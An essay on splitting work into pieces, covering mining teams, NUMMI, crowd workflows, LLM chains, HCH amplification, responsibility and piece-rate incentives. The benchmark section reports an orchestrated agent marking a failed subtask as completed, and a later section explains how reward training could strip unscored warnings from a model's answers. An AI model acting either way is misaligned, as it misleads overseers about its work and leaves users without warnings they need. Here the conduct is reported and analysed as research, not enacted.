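The comparison covers only two faces, and Trist and colleagues thought it established the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size. They expected the better conventional faces to outproduce the worse composite ones. The coal was also thicker on the composite face, so they measured output against what each face could yield. Pay is a larger problem, because a conventional group earned more by rushing its own task and leaving a mess for the next group. Of the 32 percentage points of extra work, 25 came from one group making work for another.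 The comparison therefore mixes the effect of being able to change the plan with the effect of the groups having separate interests.

A second comparison holds pay constant. Two composite teams worked side by side in the same pit, with the same machines and pay agreement. Men on one team tended to keep to one job in one place, while men on the other rotated. Over 20 months the rotating team extracted 2 or 3 per cent more of the available coal, a small but very consistent difference.

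The teams differed more when conditions worsened. In the last five months the seam grew thinner and dirtier, and each filler had to move 17.5 tons a shift. One-day absences doubled on the first panel and hardly changed on the other. Men who kept to one job tried to clear any backlog within their own shift, however bad it was. Those who rotated knew what each shift could manage, so they spread a backlog over two or three shifts. They also put their most experienced men wherever the roof was worst. Being able to rearrange the work seems to have helped little in normal conditions and much more in bad ones, although this too is based on only one team of each kind.

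Miners kept much of this independence for decades. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that it survived new machines and new payment systems, and ended only with full automation and surveillance that let managers see the work. Managers may find it hard to plan work in detail that they can't see.

### Standards that workers help to write

Paul Adler and Robert Cole's *Designed for Learning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1993), a comparison of two car plants, is evidence that detailed procedures are not in themselves the problem. At New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture between Toyota and General Motors in California, workers had narrow, specialised tasks, rotated between jobs a little, and followed detailed procedures with great discipline. At Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden, teams did much longer stretches of assembly, with wide freedom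 in how they worked and authority over decisions that managers usually make. Adler and Cole emphatically concluded that NUMMI's system was better able to keep improving while maintaining morale.

NUMMI took over a General Motors factory with a miserable record. According to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*, it used the same buildings and much the same technology, and hired mostly people who had worked there before. It soon had the best quality of any car plant in the United States and made almost twice as many vehicles with the same labour force. New machines or a new workforce therefore explain little of the change.

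Workers at NUMMI largely wrote the procedures they followed. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) draws on interviews with managers, workers and union officials at the plant. Team members timed one another with stopwatches, compared ways of doing each job, and wrote down the best as the standard for everyone. Anyone could propose a better method, and a worker with a problem could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. NUMMI used Taylor's methods of time study and written standards without assigning them to a separate planning department.

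Christian Berggren did not accept that this made NUMMI very different from Taylor's shop. In his reply in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, he called the model "revamped and intensified Taylorism". Uddevalla's closure also doesn't show that the plant had failed. Adler and Cole themselves write that it was already as productive as Volvo's main plant, and that Volvo closed two small plants to cut overheads because it had far more capacity than orders.

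NUMMI shows that a factory can standardise work down to small movements and still perform very well. Two plants are too few to tell how much of its success came from letting workers write the standards, because NUMMI also had new managers, new relations with the union and Toyota's production methods. The case also suggests that letting workers write the standards might avoid the loss that Trist and colleagues saw, at least where the work repeats. A NUMMI worker could test a better way to fit a part on the next car a minute later, whereas a miner with a collapsing roof needed to change the plan immediately, and probably only once.

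### Workflows and the crowd

On a microtask platform, the requester usually does the planning and writes the plan into software. A worker who sees that the plan will fail may have no one to tell. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied how this affects complex work by following 22 workers in six online teams, each of which used a workflow to build something for the web. They analysed the workers' chat logs, recorded activity, survey answers and finished work. The workflows helped workers coordinate, but in many cases also stopped them from changing the plan when the project required it. Retelny and colleagues suggest that complex work may be beyond any system built on fixed workflows.

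Six case studies can't establish a limit that general, and no team worked without a workflow for comparison. The argument for the claim is stronger than this evidence. Tasks can change as the work goes on, as in Kittur and colleagues' example of the article. A team building a website often learns what it needs by showing somebody a draft. Michael Bernstein, quoted in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*, said that open-ended goals "require adaptation, re-planning and change". The flash organisations of the title are temporary teams of online workers with roles and a hierarchy, whose members can propose changes to the tasks and the team's structure during the work.

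An obvious remedy is to let the crowd write the workflow. Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann tried this with Turkomatic, a system they presented in 2012. A requester typed in a large job, such as writing an essay, and a worker on Mechanical Turk either did it or split it into simpler tasks. The system passed these tasks to more workers, who could split them again, until each was small enough for one person to do at a set price. Other workers then combined the results.

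When the requester did not intervene, the crowd succeeded only some of the time. If one worker misunderstood a task, everybody below that point in the tree worked on the wrong thing. The results improved substantially when the requester could watch the plan develop and correct it. Turkomatic's workers had the authority that the conventional miners lacked, but they did not know the job as well as the composite miners, who had done three or four of the main tasks and could see the state of the coal. A Turkomatic worker saw one instruction and had to guess what the requester wanted.

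Mechanical Novel (2017), by Joy Kim, Sarah Sterman and colleagues, let workers on Mechanical Turk see the whole of each short story they wrote together. The work alternated between two stages. In the reflection stage, workers read the draft and chose one high-level goal, such as making a character's decision more believable. In the revision stage, they broke that goal into small edits and made them. Each round began from the latest draft, so workers could base the plan on what the crowd had written.

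Kim and colleagues found that Mechanical Novel's stories were better than those from a workflow in which workers improved a text in successive rounds without setting such goals. Both systems allowed repeated changes, so the advantage probably came from choosing what to change while looking at the whole story. However, a crowd worker can read a short story in one sitting, which might not have been possible with Turkomatic's larger jobs.

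### Plans written for language models and by them

Many of the same designs have since reappeared with language models in place of the crowd. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 68 papers on crowd workflows and 39 on chains, in which the output of one model call becomes part of the input to the next. Nine of the chain papers used only a straight sequence of steps, compared with one of the crowdsourcing papers. In a straight sequence, no later worker can send the work back or change the plan.

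Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then rebuilt three crowd workflows with language models: one that sorts items into categories, one that shortens text, and Mechanical Novel. Raters preferred the stories from the rebuilt Mechanical Novel to those a model wrote from a single instruction, and users could control the elements of the story more precisely. But the chain needed more explicit help than the crowd to produce varied ideas, because different people draw on different experiences, while repeated calls to the same model tend to produce more similar suggestions. The review also reports that people were better than models at choosing the next subtask, although this describes the models of 2023.

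*Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) gives a condition for when splitting a task helps a model. Call the subtasks κ₁ to κₙ, and write P for the probability of success. Splitting raises the chance of success if

P(whole task) < P(κ₁) × P(κ₂) × … × P(κₙ)

Suppose a model succeeds at an undivided task half the time. If someone splits the task into five subtasks, the model needs to succeed at each about 87 per cent of the time to match that. If it succeeds at each 90 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the whole task rises to 59 per cent.

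This takes for granted that the subtasks add up to the task. Let q be the chance that the plan is right, and r the chance that whoever carries out a wrong plan notices and repairs it. The chance of success, if a repaired plan is as good as a right one, becomes

[q + (1 − q)r] × P(κ₁) × … × P(κₙ)

With q at 80 per cent and no repairs, the model's chance of success falls from 59 to 47 per cent, which is lower than if the task were left whole. If the model repairs half of the faulty plans, its chance is 53 per cent and splitting the task is worthwhile again. The numbers are invented, but they show how strictly separating planning from doing can lower the chance of success, because it sets r to zero and the task then succeeds only if the planner's original plan is sound.

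Models have often been poor planners. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, split tasks into subgoals in a simulated world of rooms, doors and objects. On all 19 tasks that required ten or more subgoals, every model scored zero for precision. In one of these tasks, the map had eight doors and a correct plan had 20 subgoals, but Kimi-K2.5 wrote a plan with six subgoals that did not mention opening a door. The program that carried out the plans could add missing steps, so most runs continued to the end. A program that could not add steps would have stopped at the first door. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are several releases newer and may plan better.

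*OS-Marathon* (2026) tested plans on long, repetitive computer jobs. GPT-5 ran inside an agent framework called AgentS2.5, first alone and then under an orchestrator, a program that broke the job into subtasks and assigned them one at a time. Adding only the orchestrator made the results worse. In one orchestrated run, the agent looked in the wrong folder for a file it had to upload again, couldn't find it, and reported failure, leaving the computer in a corrupted state. The subtask was still reported as completed, and the job was finished incorrectly.

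A human demonstration of the job improved the results with or without the orchestrator. It brought GPT-5 close to GPT-5.4, a newer model with built-in training in computer use. The demonstration, by a person who knew the job, conveyed the logic of the work, including how one step leads to the next, while the orchestrator's automatic splitting supplied only a list of pieces.

Plans by knowledgeable designers help in other settings too. In *O-Researcher* (2026), GPT-5 wrote research reports, and a workflow that divided each question into parallel parts raised its overall score from 42.9 to 48.8 with five steps and 49.6 with ten. Such questions suit a fixed plan. For example, the workflow split a task about an adaptation into narrative, logistics and authenticity, and none of these parts had to wait for the others. In *ACONIC*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues chose the pieces using a formal measure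 of how tightly a problem's constraints are linked, much as the tram table did for the two engineering teams. Accuracy on logic puzzles and database queries rose by 10 to 40 percentage points.

The benefit may shrink as models improve. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with two ways of splitting questions that require several facts. Splitting improved accuracy less in the strongest models. But disagreement between the split and direct answers was often a sign of an error, so a second way of dividing a question can still be useful as a check.

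A correct plan can also fail because one piece is unusually hard. *LEAD* used the Checkers Jumping puzzle, in which n red and n blue pieces in a row must swap places by sliding or jumping into a single gap. The shortest solution has (n + 1)² − 1 moves. A system that split the puzzle into the smallest possible steps could not get beyond n = 11, or 143 moves. The model consistently made errors on a few hard moves, and no later step could correct them.

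*LEAD* addressed this by letting the model look a short way ahead at each step, to test whether a move would lead to trouble, and by combining several overlapping attempts. OpenAI's o4-mini could then solve the puzzle up to n = 13, or 195 moves. The improvement is modest and the puzzle is artificial, but the gain came from giving the worker on each small step a little of the planner's view, as rotation did for the miners.

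### Where the safety of HCH comes from

The people in HCH, the idealised limit of amplification, also work on small pieces, and somebody has to decide how they should split a question. The researcher William Saunders described three ways to picture this, and in each the case for safety depends on someone different.

In the picture Saunders named after Mechanical Turk, a man called Bob takes a job on the platform. Bob sees one question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, asks other workers some subquestions, and writes an answer. The argument for the system's safety is that Bob means well, reasons with ordinary human concepts, and writes to other workers in ordinary language that someone can read and check. Saunders thought this argument incomplete, because a very large network of Bobs might hand control to some unsafe process, deliberately or by accident, and nothing in Bob's job involves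 designing the network to prevent it.

A team of safety researchers led by Alice builds the lookup table by writing down 100 million questions meant to capture all human reasoning. For each question, they add the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the answers. The system then just follows the table, with no Bob involved. Its safety depends on what Alice's team knows, what it has proved about the table and how well it has tested it.

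Bob returns in the version with an overseer's manual. Alice's team writes the manual on splitting questions safely, runs many experiments with people like Bob, and monitors the quality of the work. Bob studies the manual and applies it. He is needed because the full table would be too long to write, and he is in effect a compressed copy of it. Saunders compares him to a translator, because nobody can list every ten-word English sentence with its German equivalent, but a trained person can translate any of them.

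Although a person answers every question in this last picture, the argument for safety now depends mainly on whether Alice's team wrote a good manual and correctly predicted how people would apply it. Taylor made a similar change in machine shops. Once the planning department had worked out the speeds and cuts, a shop's results depended less on how much each machinist knew about metal and more on whether the card was right. One advantage is that Alice's team can spend years on a rule that Bob would have had to invent in fifteen minutes. Another is that other experts can inspect the manual before anyone uses it.

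It also has the drawback of the instruction card. Part of amplification's appeal was that it would learn to reason in ways people endorse, and so might cope with problems researchers had not foreseen. In a discussion of the three pictures, a critic objected that this benefit is lost with the lookup table, and with the manual if people only apply its rules, because researchers must again notice and solve every important problem in advance. Saunders agreed to some extent. Unlike a lookup table, Bob could still use judgement, for example by recognising a typing error and answering the intended question. Alice's team could also add safeguards, such as a thousand extra questions that check whether an answer makes sense. But if each Bob sees only a very short message, he can notice and correct only a limited range of mistakes.

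Letting Bob revise the manual would be harder than letting NUMMI's workers revise their standards. A worker who fitted a car door badly could see the gap. But a rule that splits a question badly may produce sensible answers to every subquestion and a wrong answer several levels up, where the Bob who applied the rule will never see it. If Bob could instead ignore the manual whenever it seemed wrong, he would be like a Turkomatic worker, free to change the plan without knowing its purpose.

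## Responsibility and pay for pieces

Suppose a rule in Alice's manual for HCH splits a question badly, and a city buys the wrong trams on the system's advice. Nobody is responsible for the bad advice, because every Bob can show that he answered the question he was given as the manual told him to, and Alice's team can show that the rule passed all its tests.

Paying by the piece can also make divided work worse. A worker who earns a fixed sum per answer has a reason to answer quickly and no reason to raise a doubt. This problem and the loss of responsibility can each occur without the other. Officials on fixed salaries, with no output to count, can cause a disaster that nobody is held responsible for. A roofer who does a whole job alone is clearly responsible for it, but may still skimp on what the customer can't see if he charges by the square metre.

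### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the lack of an answerable person "the problem of many hands". He wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or by blaming everyone together, but Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether something each official did or failed to do helped cause the result, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

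*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines an excuse officials give, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in organisations because people are easy to replace. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each possible replacement in turn, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore sets aside any other act that would have been enough to produce the result, and counts an act as a cause if the result would not then have happened without it. He also limits ignorance as an excuse. Failing to foresee a drilling crew's particular mistake does not excuse an oil executive, because a competent executive should know that strong pressure to finish quickly makes such mistakes likely.

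By these tests, more people are responsible than the excuses suggest, but their failings may still not account for all of the harm. With the Mars Climate Orbiter, somebody let a program write its results in the wrong unit, and the navigators raised their concerns only informally. Neither failing seems proportionate to the loss of a spacecraft, and the two combined are not much closer.

Thompson proposes appointing particular people to monitor an organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many people contributed to it. These overseers need to be independent of the people they watch and to know those people's work well. The two requirements conflict, because much of the best information comes from friends inside the organisation.

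Investigators can also avoid the question of responsibility. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individual in its 567-page report. A co-chair later said that naming culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson finds this reasoning understandable, but argues that officials learn less from an account that leaves out who could have acted differently.

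His argument is about who deserves blame, and it does not show that people work less well when nobody can tell who did what. Psychologists have studied this as social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies, mostly laboratory experiments, and found that people put in less effort when the group combined its members' output, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people working alone try harder than the average member of a group. People loafed less when someone could evaluate each person's contribution, or when they found the task meaningful.

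Dividing a job into separate pieces is one way to make each worker's contribution visible. A requester on Mechanical Turk could see which account had submitted each piece, so a worker could not slack off unnoticed, as someone clapping in an audience can. The requester could therefore reduce loafing without making any worker responsible for the whole job. Separate pieces are also easy to count, which makes it tempting to pay workers by the piece.

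### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. Its example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not the curiosity and clear thinking that teachers also encourage. Tying pay more closely to test scores makes the teacher work harder on basic skills and may take time away from encouraging curiosity and clear thinking.

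Let t₁ be effort on the measured task and t₂ effort on the other. The employer sees x, which is t₁ plus a random error, and pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of x. The worker's effort has a private cost, C(t₁, t₂), and is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the employer. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best piece rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The numerator is therefore the value of an extra unit of measured effort, minus the value of the effort it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²), because the worker's income then depends partly on luck.

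An invented example shows how the effort moves. Someone labels images for a requester who can count images but not check how carefully the worker studied each one. Call effort on getting through images "speed" and effort on difficult cases "care". People do some work willingly, so let the private cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂)

The last term is the satisfaction of working, and the term before it makes each kind of effort more tiring the more the worker does of the other. Nobody pays for care, so the worker adds it only while it is worthwhile for its own sake, up to t₂ = 6 − ½t₁. Each extra unit of speed therefore reduces care by half a unit. Suppose a unit of speed is worth 1 to the requester and a unit of care is worth 3.

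| Piece rate | Speed | Care | Total effort | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

At the highest rate, the worker puts in 50 per cent more effort and the result is worth a quarter less. The formula's numerator is 1 − 3 × ½, or −½, so the requester would ideally charge workers for each image. But workers could then submit fewer images, so in practice the requester should pay a fixed wage. If speed were worth 2 instead of 1, the numerator would be +½ and a modest piece rate would help.

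Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder who can shift effort freely between finishing on time and attention to detail, when the customer can measure only the first. If the job is worthless without any attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even when the builder is indifferent to risk, because any bonus for finishing early would lead the builder to put all effort into the schedule.

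Dividing the work differently can also solve the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. For example, a factory can pay machine operators by the piece without ruining its machines if somebody else maintains them. They also find that just one worker should be responsible for each task. However, their model does not include the effort of making the separate pieces fit together.

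Some firms pay people as the model predicts. Studies of the American electronics industry found that companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue before costs, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a strong bonus would lead these managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value. This evidence shows which contracts firms choose, but it doesn't show that workers under other contracts would shift their effort as the model assumes.

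### Where piecework could go

Piecework has historically been limited to jobs that somebody could measure, price and evaluate by the piece. Alkhatib and colleagues describe how the Santa Fe Railway used "efficiency experts" to set a standard time for each of thousands of operations, with clerks and inspectors to run the system. This worked for uniform tasks but would not have worked for scientific research, where nobody can say how many attempts a step will take. Robert Hart added that a piece rate encourages quantity at the expense of quality whenever quality is harder to measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

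The measurements could also be wrong because workers stood to gain from distorting them. Alkhatib and colleagues recount that some workers deliberately slowed down for the experts who timed them, a practice known as "the Fix". Working slowly while being timed meant an easier standard afterwards.

Software has made counting much easier. A platform can record every click, scroll and keystroke, which Taylor's observers could not do. But Alkhatib and colleagues found that evaluating work was still about as hard as it had been for the railway's experts. The quality of a logo depends partly on the client's taste, and the ratings that crowd workers receive are known to be inflated. This limit matters for scalable oversight because piecework never spread far into work whose results are hard to judge.

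### What workers know about the purpose

If workers care about the purpose of their work, telling them about it might protect quality that their pay doesn't reward. Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested this in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* with 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers from the United States and India, who did not know they were in an experiment. The workers marked the centres of cells in medical images. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned ten cents for the first image, nine for the second, and so on down to two cents, and could stop whenever they liked.

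One group learned that the cells were tumour cells and that the labels would help cancer researchers. A second group was told only to mark "objects of interest". A third received the same instructions and a warning that its labels would be discarded.

| What workers were told | Finished at least one image | Finished five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels help cancer research | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
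| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Labels will be discarded | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

The accuracy figures are averages across workers. When Chandler and Kapelner analysed accuracy image by image, knowing the purpose made no clear difference, while the warning lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Knowing the purpose led people to do more work, with little improvement in its quality.

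The warning removed both a reason to care and any chance that someone would check the labels. A survey at the end suggests that losing the chance of a check mattered more, because workers who received the warning did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than workers who were told nothing about its purpose. The survey reached only people who finished, so it is not conclusive, but the result is consistent with Karau and Williams's finding that people try harder when someone can evaluate their individual contribution.

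Accuracy was also about 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth, which paid two cents each. Careless workers may have been more likely to continue, or people may have sped up as the pay fell. Either way, a requester who counted only images would have thought the workers who continued past ten were the most productive.

### Workers who handed the task to a model

By 2023, crowd workers could use ChatGPT to finish writing tasks faster. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. The task came from an older experiment on how information gets lost as people pass summaries to one another. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the human summaries in that experiment from summaries written by ChatGPT. It classified 21 of the 46 new summaries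 as written by a model, or 15 with a much stricter threshold, which gives a range of 33 to 46 per cent. The sample was small, but the program correctly classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran a follow-up in July 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, and found a similar share, about a third, among 168 workers on the research platform Prolific. They then tested ways to prevent model use on 720 more workers. They estimated that 28 per cent of the summaries came from a model when workers faced no restrictions. Combining a direct request not to use one with either showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste lowered this to 16 per cent. A mild request for a summary "in your own words" had little effect. Of the 31 workers who gave themselves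 away by working impossibly fast or pasting in parts of ChatGPT's web page, 11 admitted using a model.

The summaries that seemed to come from models were better by the obvious measure, keeping 40 per cent of the abstract's important keywords compared with 31 per cent for the others, but they were also much more alike. Using a model may be an improvement for a requester who wants a good summary, and Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all such use as cheating. But the summaries are useless to a researcher who wants to know what people leave out when they summarise, however many keywords they keep. That researcher pays for text but needs a person to have written it, which is hard to check.

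Measures to protect a quality that isn't measured can worsen one that is. Among summaries that people apparently wrote themselves, directly asking them not to use a model reduced the share of keywords kept by about 6 percentage points. These estimates are from 2023, and models and people's habits have changed a lot since then. But a worker paid a dollar per summary still earns more per hour by finishing sooner.

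### Rewarding a copy for its piece

A copy of a model doesn't need an income and cannot quit a dull task, so some of these effects don't arise when the workers are models. But something still has to replace pay as an incentive. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare a firm with a system of AI agents in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. In the firm, incentives depend on contracts, how visible each task is, and the balance of risk and reward. In the agent system, they depend on a reward function, a rule for scoring each result that designers choose when they build or deploy the system.

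Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well. Suppose one copy of the model estimates the cost of a tram tunnel, and a person who sees only that estimate scores it for clarity and detail. The estimate assumes dry ground. A warning about this would help the copy that plans the route, but it would make the estimate longer and less tidy. If warnings tend to lower the score, training will gradually remove them, and the quality that nobody measures will again suffer. This would happen even though no one wanted it and the model has no career to advance.

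In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the two tasks compete because effort is tiring. An AI model does not tire, but it may have a limit on its output or thinking tokens, in which case writing a warning leaves less room for work that earns a score. An engineer can raise that limit much more easily than a factory can lengthen the working day. Raising it would not help if the warning itself lowered the score.

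The economists' main remedy, a fixed wage, does not work on a model in training. A teacher on a flat salary may still encourage curiosity, because teachers often like to. But if every answer gets the same reward, training favors no answer over another and, on average, leaves the model unchanged. Any care the model takes must then come from earlier training. Having a separate copy of the model write the warnings would not solve this either, since someone would still have to decide which warnings deserved a reward.

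### Tracing a result to one piece

Designers could instead reward every copy for the quality of the final report, so that no copy gains by leaving out a warning that another needs. But it would still be hard to tell during training which pieces made the report good or bad, a problem known in machine learning as credit assignment.

Suppose a report has 20 pieces, each right 95 per cent of the time, and the report is right only if every piece is. When a copy gets its own piece right, the whole report is right with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 per cent. The rest of the time, that copy scores zero because of another copy's mistake. With 100 pieces, a copy that does its part correctly is rewarded in fewer than one run in a hundred. Training can still work, because a wrong piece never earns a reward, but it needs far more runs than if each piece were scored separately.

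Engineers can run the team again with one piece replaced by a correct one and everything else unchanged, which a city with a badly planned tram line cannot do. If the report is now right, the old piece was at fault. This is the usual test of cause, under which a person's act caused a result if the result would have been different without it. As Thompson said, the test fails when either of two mistakes is enough to ruin the result. If the tunnel estimate and the interest rate are both wrong, correcting only one still leaves the report wrong, so the test clears both pieces, just as "someone else would have done it" excuses everyone.

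One way round this is to replace the pieces in every possible order and divide the credit according to how often replacing each one changes the result. With two mistakes, each gets half the blame. But with 20 pieces there are more than a million (2²⁰) combinations of old and replaced pieces, so engineers would have to test a sample.

All these methods require someone who can tell whether the final report is right. When nobody can, the reward must come either from judgements of the pieces, which brings the measurement problem, or from a party with a reason to find the faulty piece, such as the opposing model in debate.

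### Who answers for a team of agents

Finding the copy that made a mistake helps engineers repair the system, but a copy cannot lose a licence or pay compensation. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) points out that groups of agents may divide up work like a company without the employment relations and moral obligations that help hold a company together. People have to reconstruct what happened from traces, which are records of what each agent read, did and passed on. A lawyer remains accountable for advice that agents helped prepare, and an engineer for software that agents wrote.

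Liu therefore proposes rules for the point where agents' work enters an organisation. The rules should specify which results people may use, what evidence must accompany those results, and which decisions a person must make. A law firm may find a slightly worse answer with a clear record of its evidence more useful than a better one that no one can trace.

Work is easier to divide than responsibility for it. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that whether a company can hand a piece of work to outside agents depends on how much it costs to check the result and whether someone else can take responsibility for it. Extracting figures from invoices is a good candidate if the company can check them cheaply and the supplier accepts liability for errors. An auditor's signature is not a good candidate, because clients and regulators need a particular firm to be responsible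 for it, though the auditor may still use agents for much of the work that leads up to it. The paper supports the theory with illustrations from law, medicine and other fields, not with data on what companies have done.

They also describe how responsibility can gradually disappear. Somebody writes an instruction telling an agent which insurance claims to pass to a manager. The instruction now works as company policy, but it may have no tests, no record of changes and no owner, whereas Alice's manual would have a team responsible for it. As such instructions accumulate, so does what Hydari and Muzaffar call "rule debt", the work of finding them all and reconciling them with the company's official policy.

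By Thompson's standard, the lawyer who signs the advice should know what kinds of mistakes such agents make and arrange to catch them, but need not have foreseen one agent's particular mistake. To do this, the lawyer must know how the agents divide the work and be independent enough to refuse to sign, and a lawyer with ten minutes to approve a hundred pages has little such knowledge or independence.

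## Inspection, duplicate work and shared mistakes

A lawyer with ten minutes to check a hundred pages can divide them among other people. Alkhatib and colleagues describe how the astronomer George Airy had two people do each calculation for his navigation tables and a third, who did not need to understand astronomy, compare the answers. If the answers differed, at least one was wrong, and somebody could redo that step before the mistake affected later calculations.

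The French engineer Gaspard de Prony had already used duplicate work on a larger scale. Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, described de Prony's workshop in an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy. The workshop made mathematical tables for the French government. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight skilled calculators turned them into starting numbers. Sixty to eighty people, few of whom knew more than basic arithmetic, then filled in the tables by adding and subtracting. The skilled calculators compared two sets of results that different people had worked out independently.

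This check fails when both workers make the same mistake. Dionysius Lardner collected examples in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article that some catalogues list under Babbage's name. De Prony had often received the same wrong number from three or more people working separately. Two people who independently calculated a star catalogue gave the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei, and the man who examined the catalogue afterwards missed it. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error and recalculated the position, but he got the same wrong figure and found the mistake only on his second attempt.

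People tend to make mistakes in the same places. Lardner lists nineteen errors in a book of logarithms published in 1792, and eighteen of them were mistakes in carrying a digit. Two people who add the same column face the same difficult carry. But duplicate work still exposed these errors, when someone compared the book with a French manuscript whose author had calculated independently.

Copying spreads errors more widely. Thirteen sets of logarithm tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 contained the same six errors, as did tables from Paris, Berlin and Florence and a set printed in Chinese. All six came from a book published in Gouda in 1628. Babbage warned Davy that people computing independently from the same faulty tables "will agree in the same errors".

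Lardner was making the case for Babbage's machine, so he had reason to emphasise human failures. According to *Automatic Computation*, a history of Babbage's methods, Lardner also counted more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes of tables. Neither the count nor the anecdotes show how many mistakes duplicate work had caught before the tables were printed.

### Find, fix and verify

Two people who shorten the same sentence will usually write different versions, and both may be good, so their work can't be checked by seeing whether it matches, as numbers can. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) designed a way to check this kind of work in *Soylent*, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent paragraphs to workers on Mechanical Turk to shorten or proofread.

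About 30 per cent of the results from such open-ended tasks were poor. One worker, given a paragraph full of mistakes, corrected a single letter. Another, asked to reword a phrase, inserted ten synonyms in a row. The method, called Find-Fix-Verify, limits what any one worker can do:

1. Find: up to ten workers mark passages that need changing. The system keeps the passages that at least 20 per cent of them mark.
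2. Fix: three to five workers see the whole paragraph but rewrite only the marked passage.
3. Verify: three to five new workers vote on the rewrites.

A lazy worker who both found and fixed errors could choose the easiest one and ignore the rest. Separating finding from fixing also makes clear which rewrites are alternatives, so people can vote on them.

Soylent cut five test texts to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length. Workers suggested 126 rewrites, of which 37 were ungrammatical. Voting in the Verify stage removed 19 of the 37, along with 15 rewrites that were fine. The share of ungrammatical rewrites therefore fell only from 29 per cent to 20 per cent (18 of the remaining 92). Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average, including 38 cents for the votes.

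Proofreading went better. Workers found 33 of the 49 errors in five other texts and fixed 29, although 28 of the 62 corrections they had proposed were ungrammatical. The voters had an easier job here because they only had to pick the best correction for each passage, whereas those checking the shortened texts had to reject every bad rewrite.

Bernstein and colleagues concluded that workers are much better at checking than at writing. The proofreading results support this, but the shortening results do not. In the shortening task, voters misjudged 33 of the 126 rewrites (26 per cent), hardly better than the writers' own error rate.

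Voting also can't catch a mistake that none of the workers know enough to spot. One text had "GUI" (graphical user interface) where the author meant "GUIs". None of the workers knew the abbreviation, so the mistake stayed in.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three workers answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when all three are wrong or exactly two are:

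0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent. Now suppose that half the time the workers are not independent, perhaps because they all rely on the same reference book. In those cases they are all right or all wrong together, and one draw decides for everybody. Anchan and Sen give a formula for this. Let ε be each worker's error rate, ρ the chance of a shared draw, and M(N) the chance of a wrong majority among N independent workers. The chance that the vote is wrong is

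E(N) = ρε + (1 − ρ) × M(N)

For three workers, this is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028, or 6.4 per cent. Adding workers reduces M(N) but does not change the first term, which is 5 per cent.

| Workers | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, shared draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
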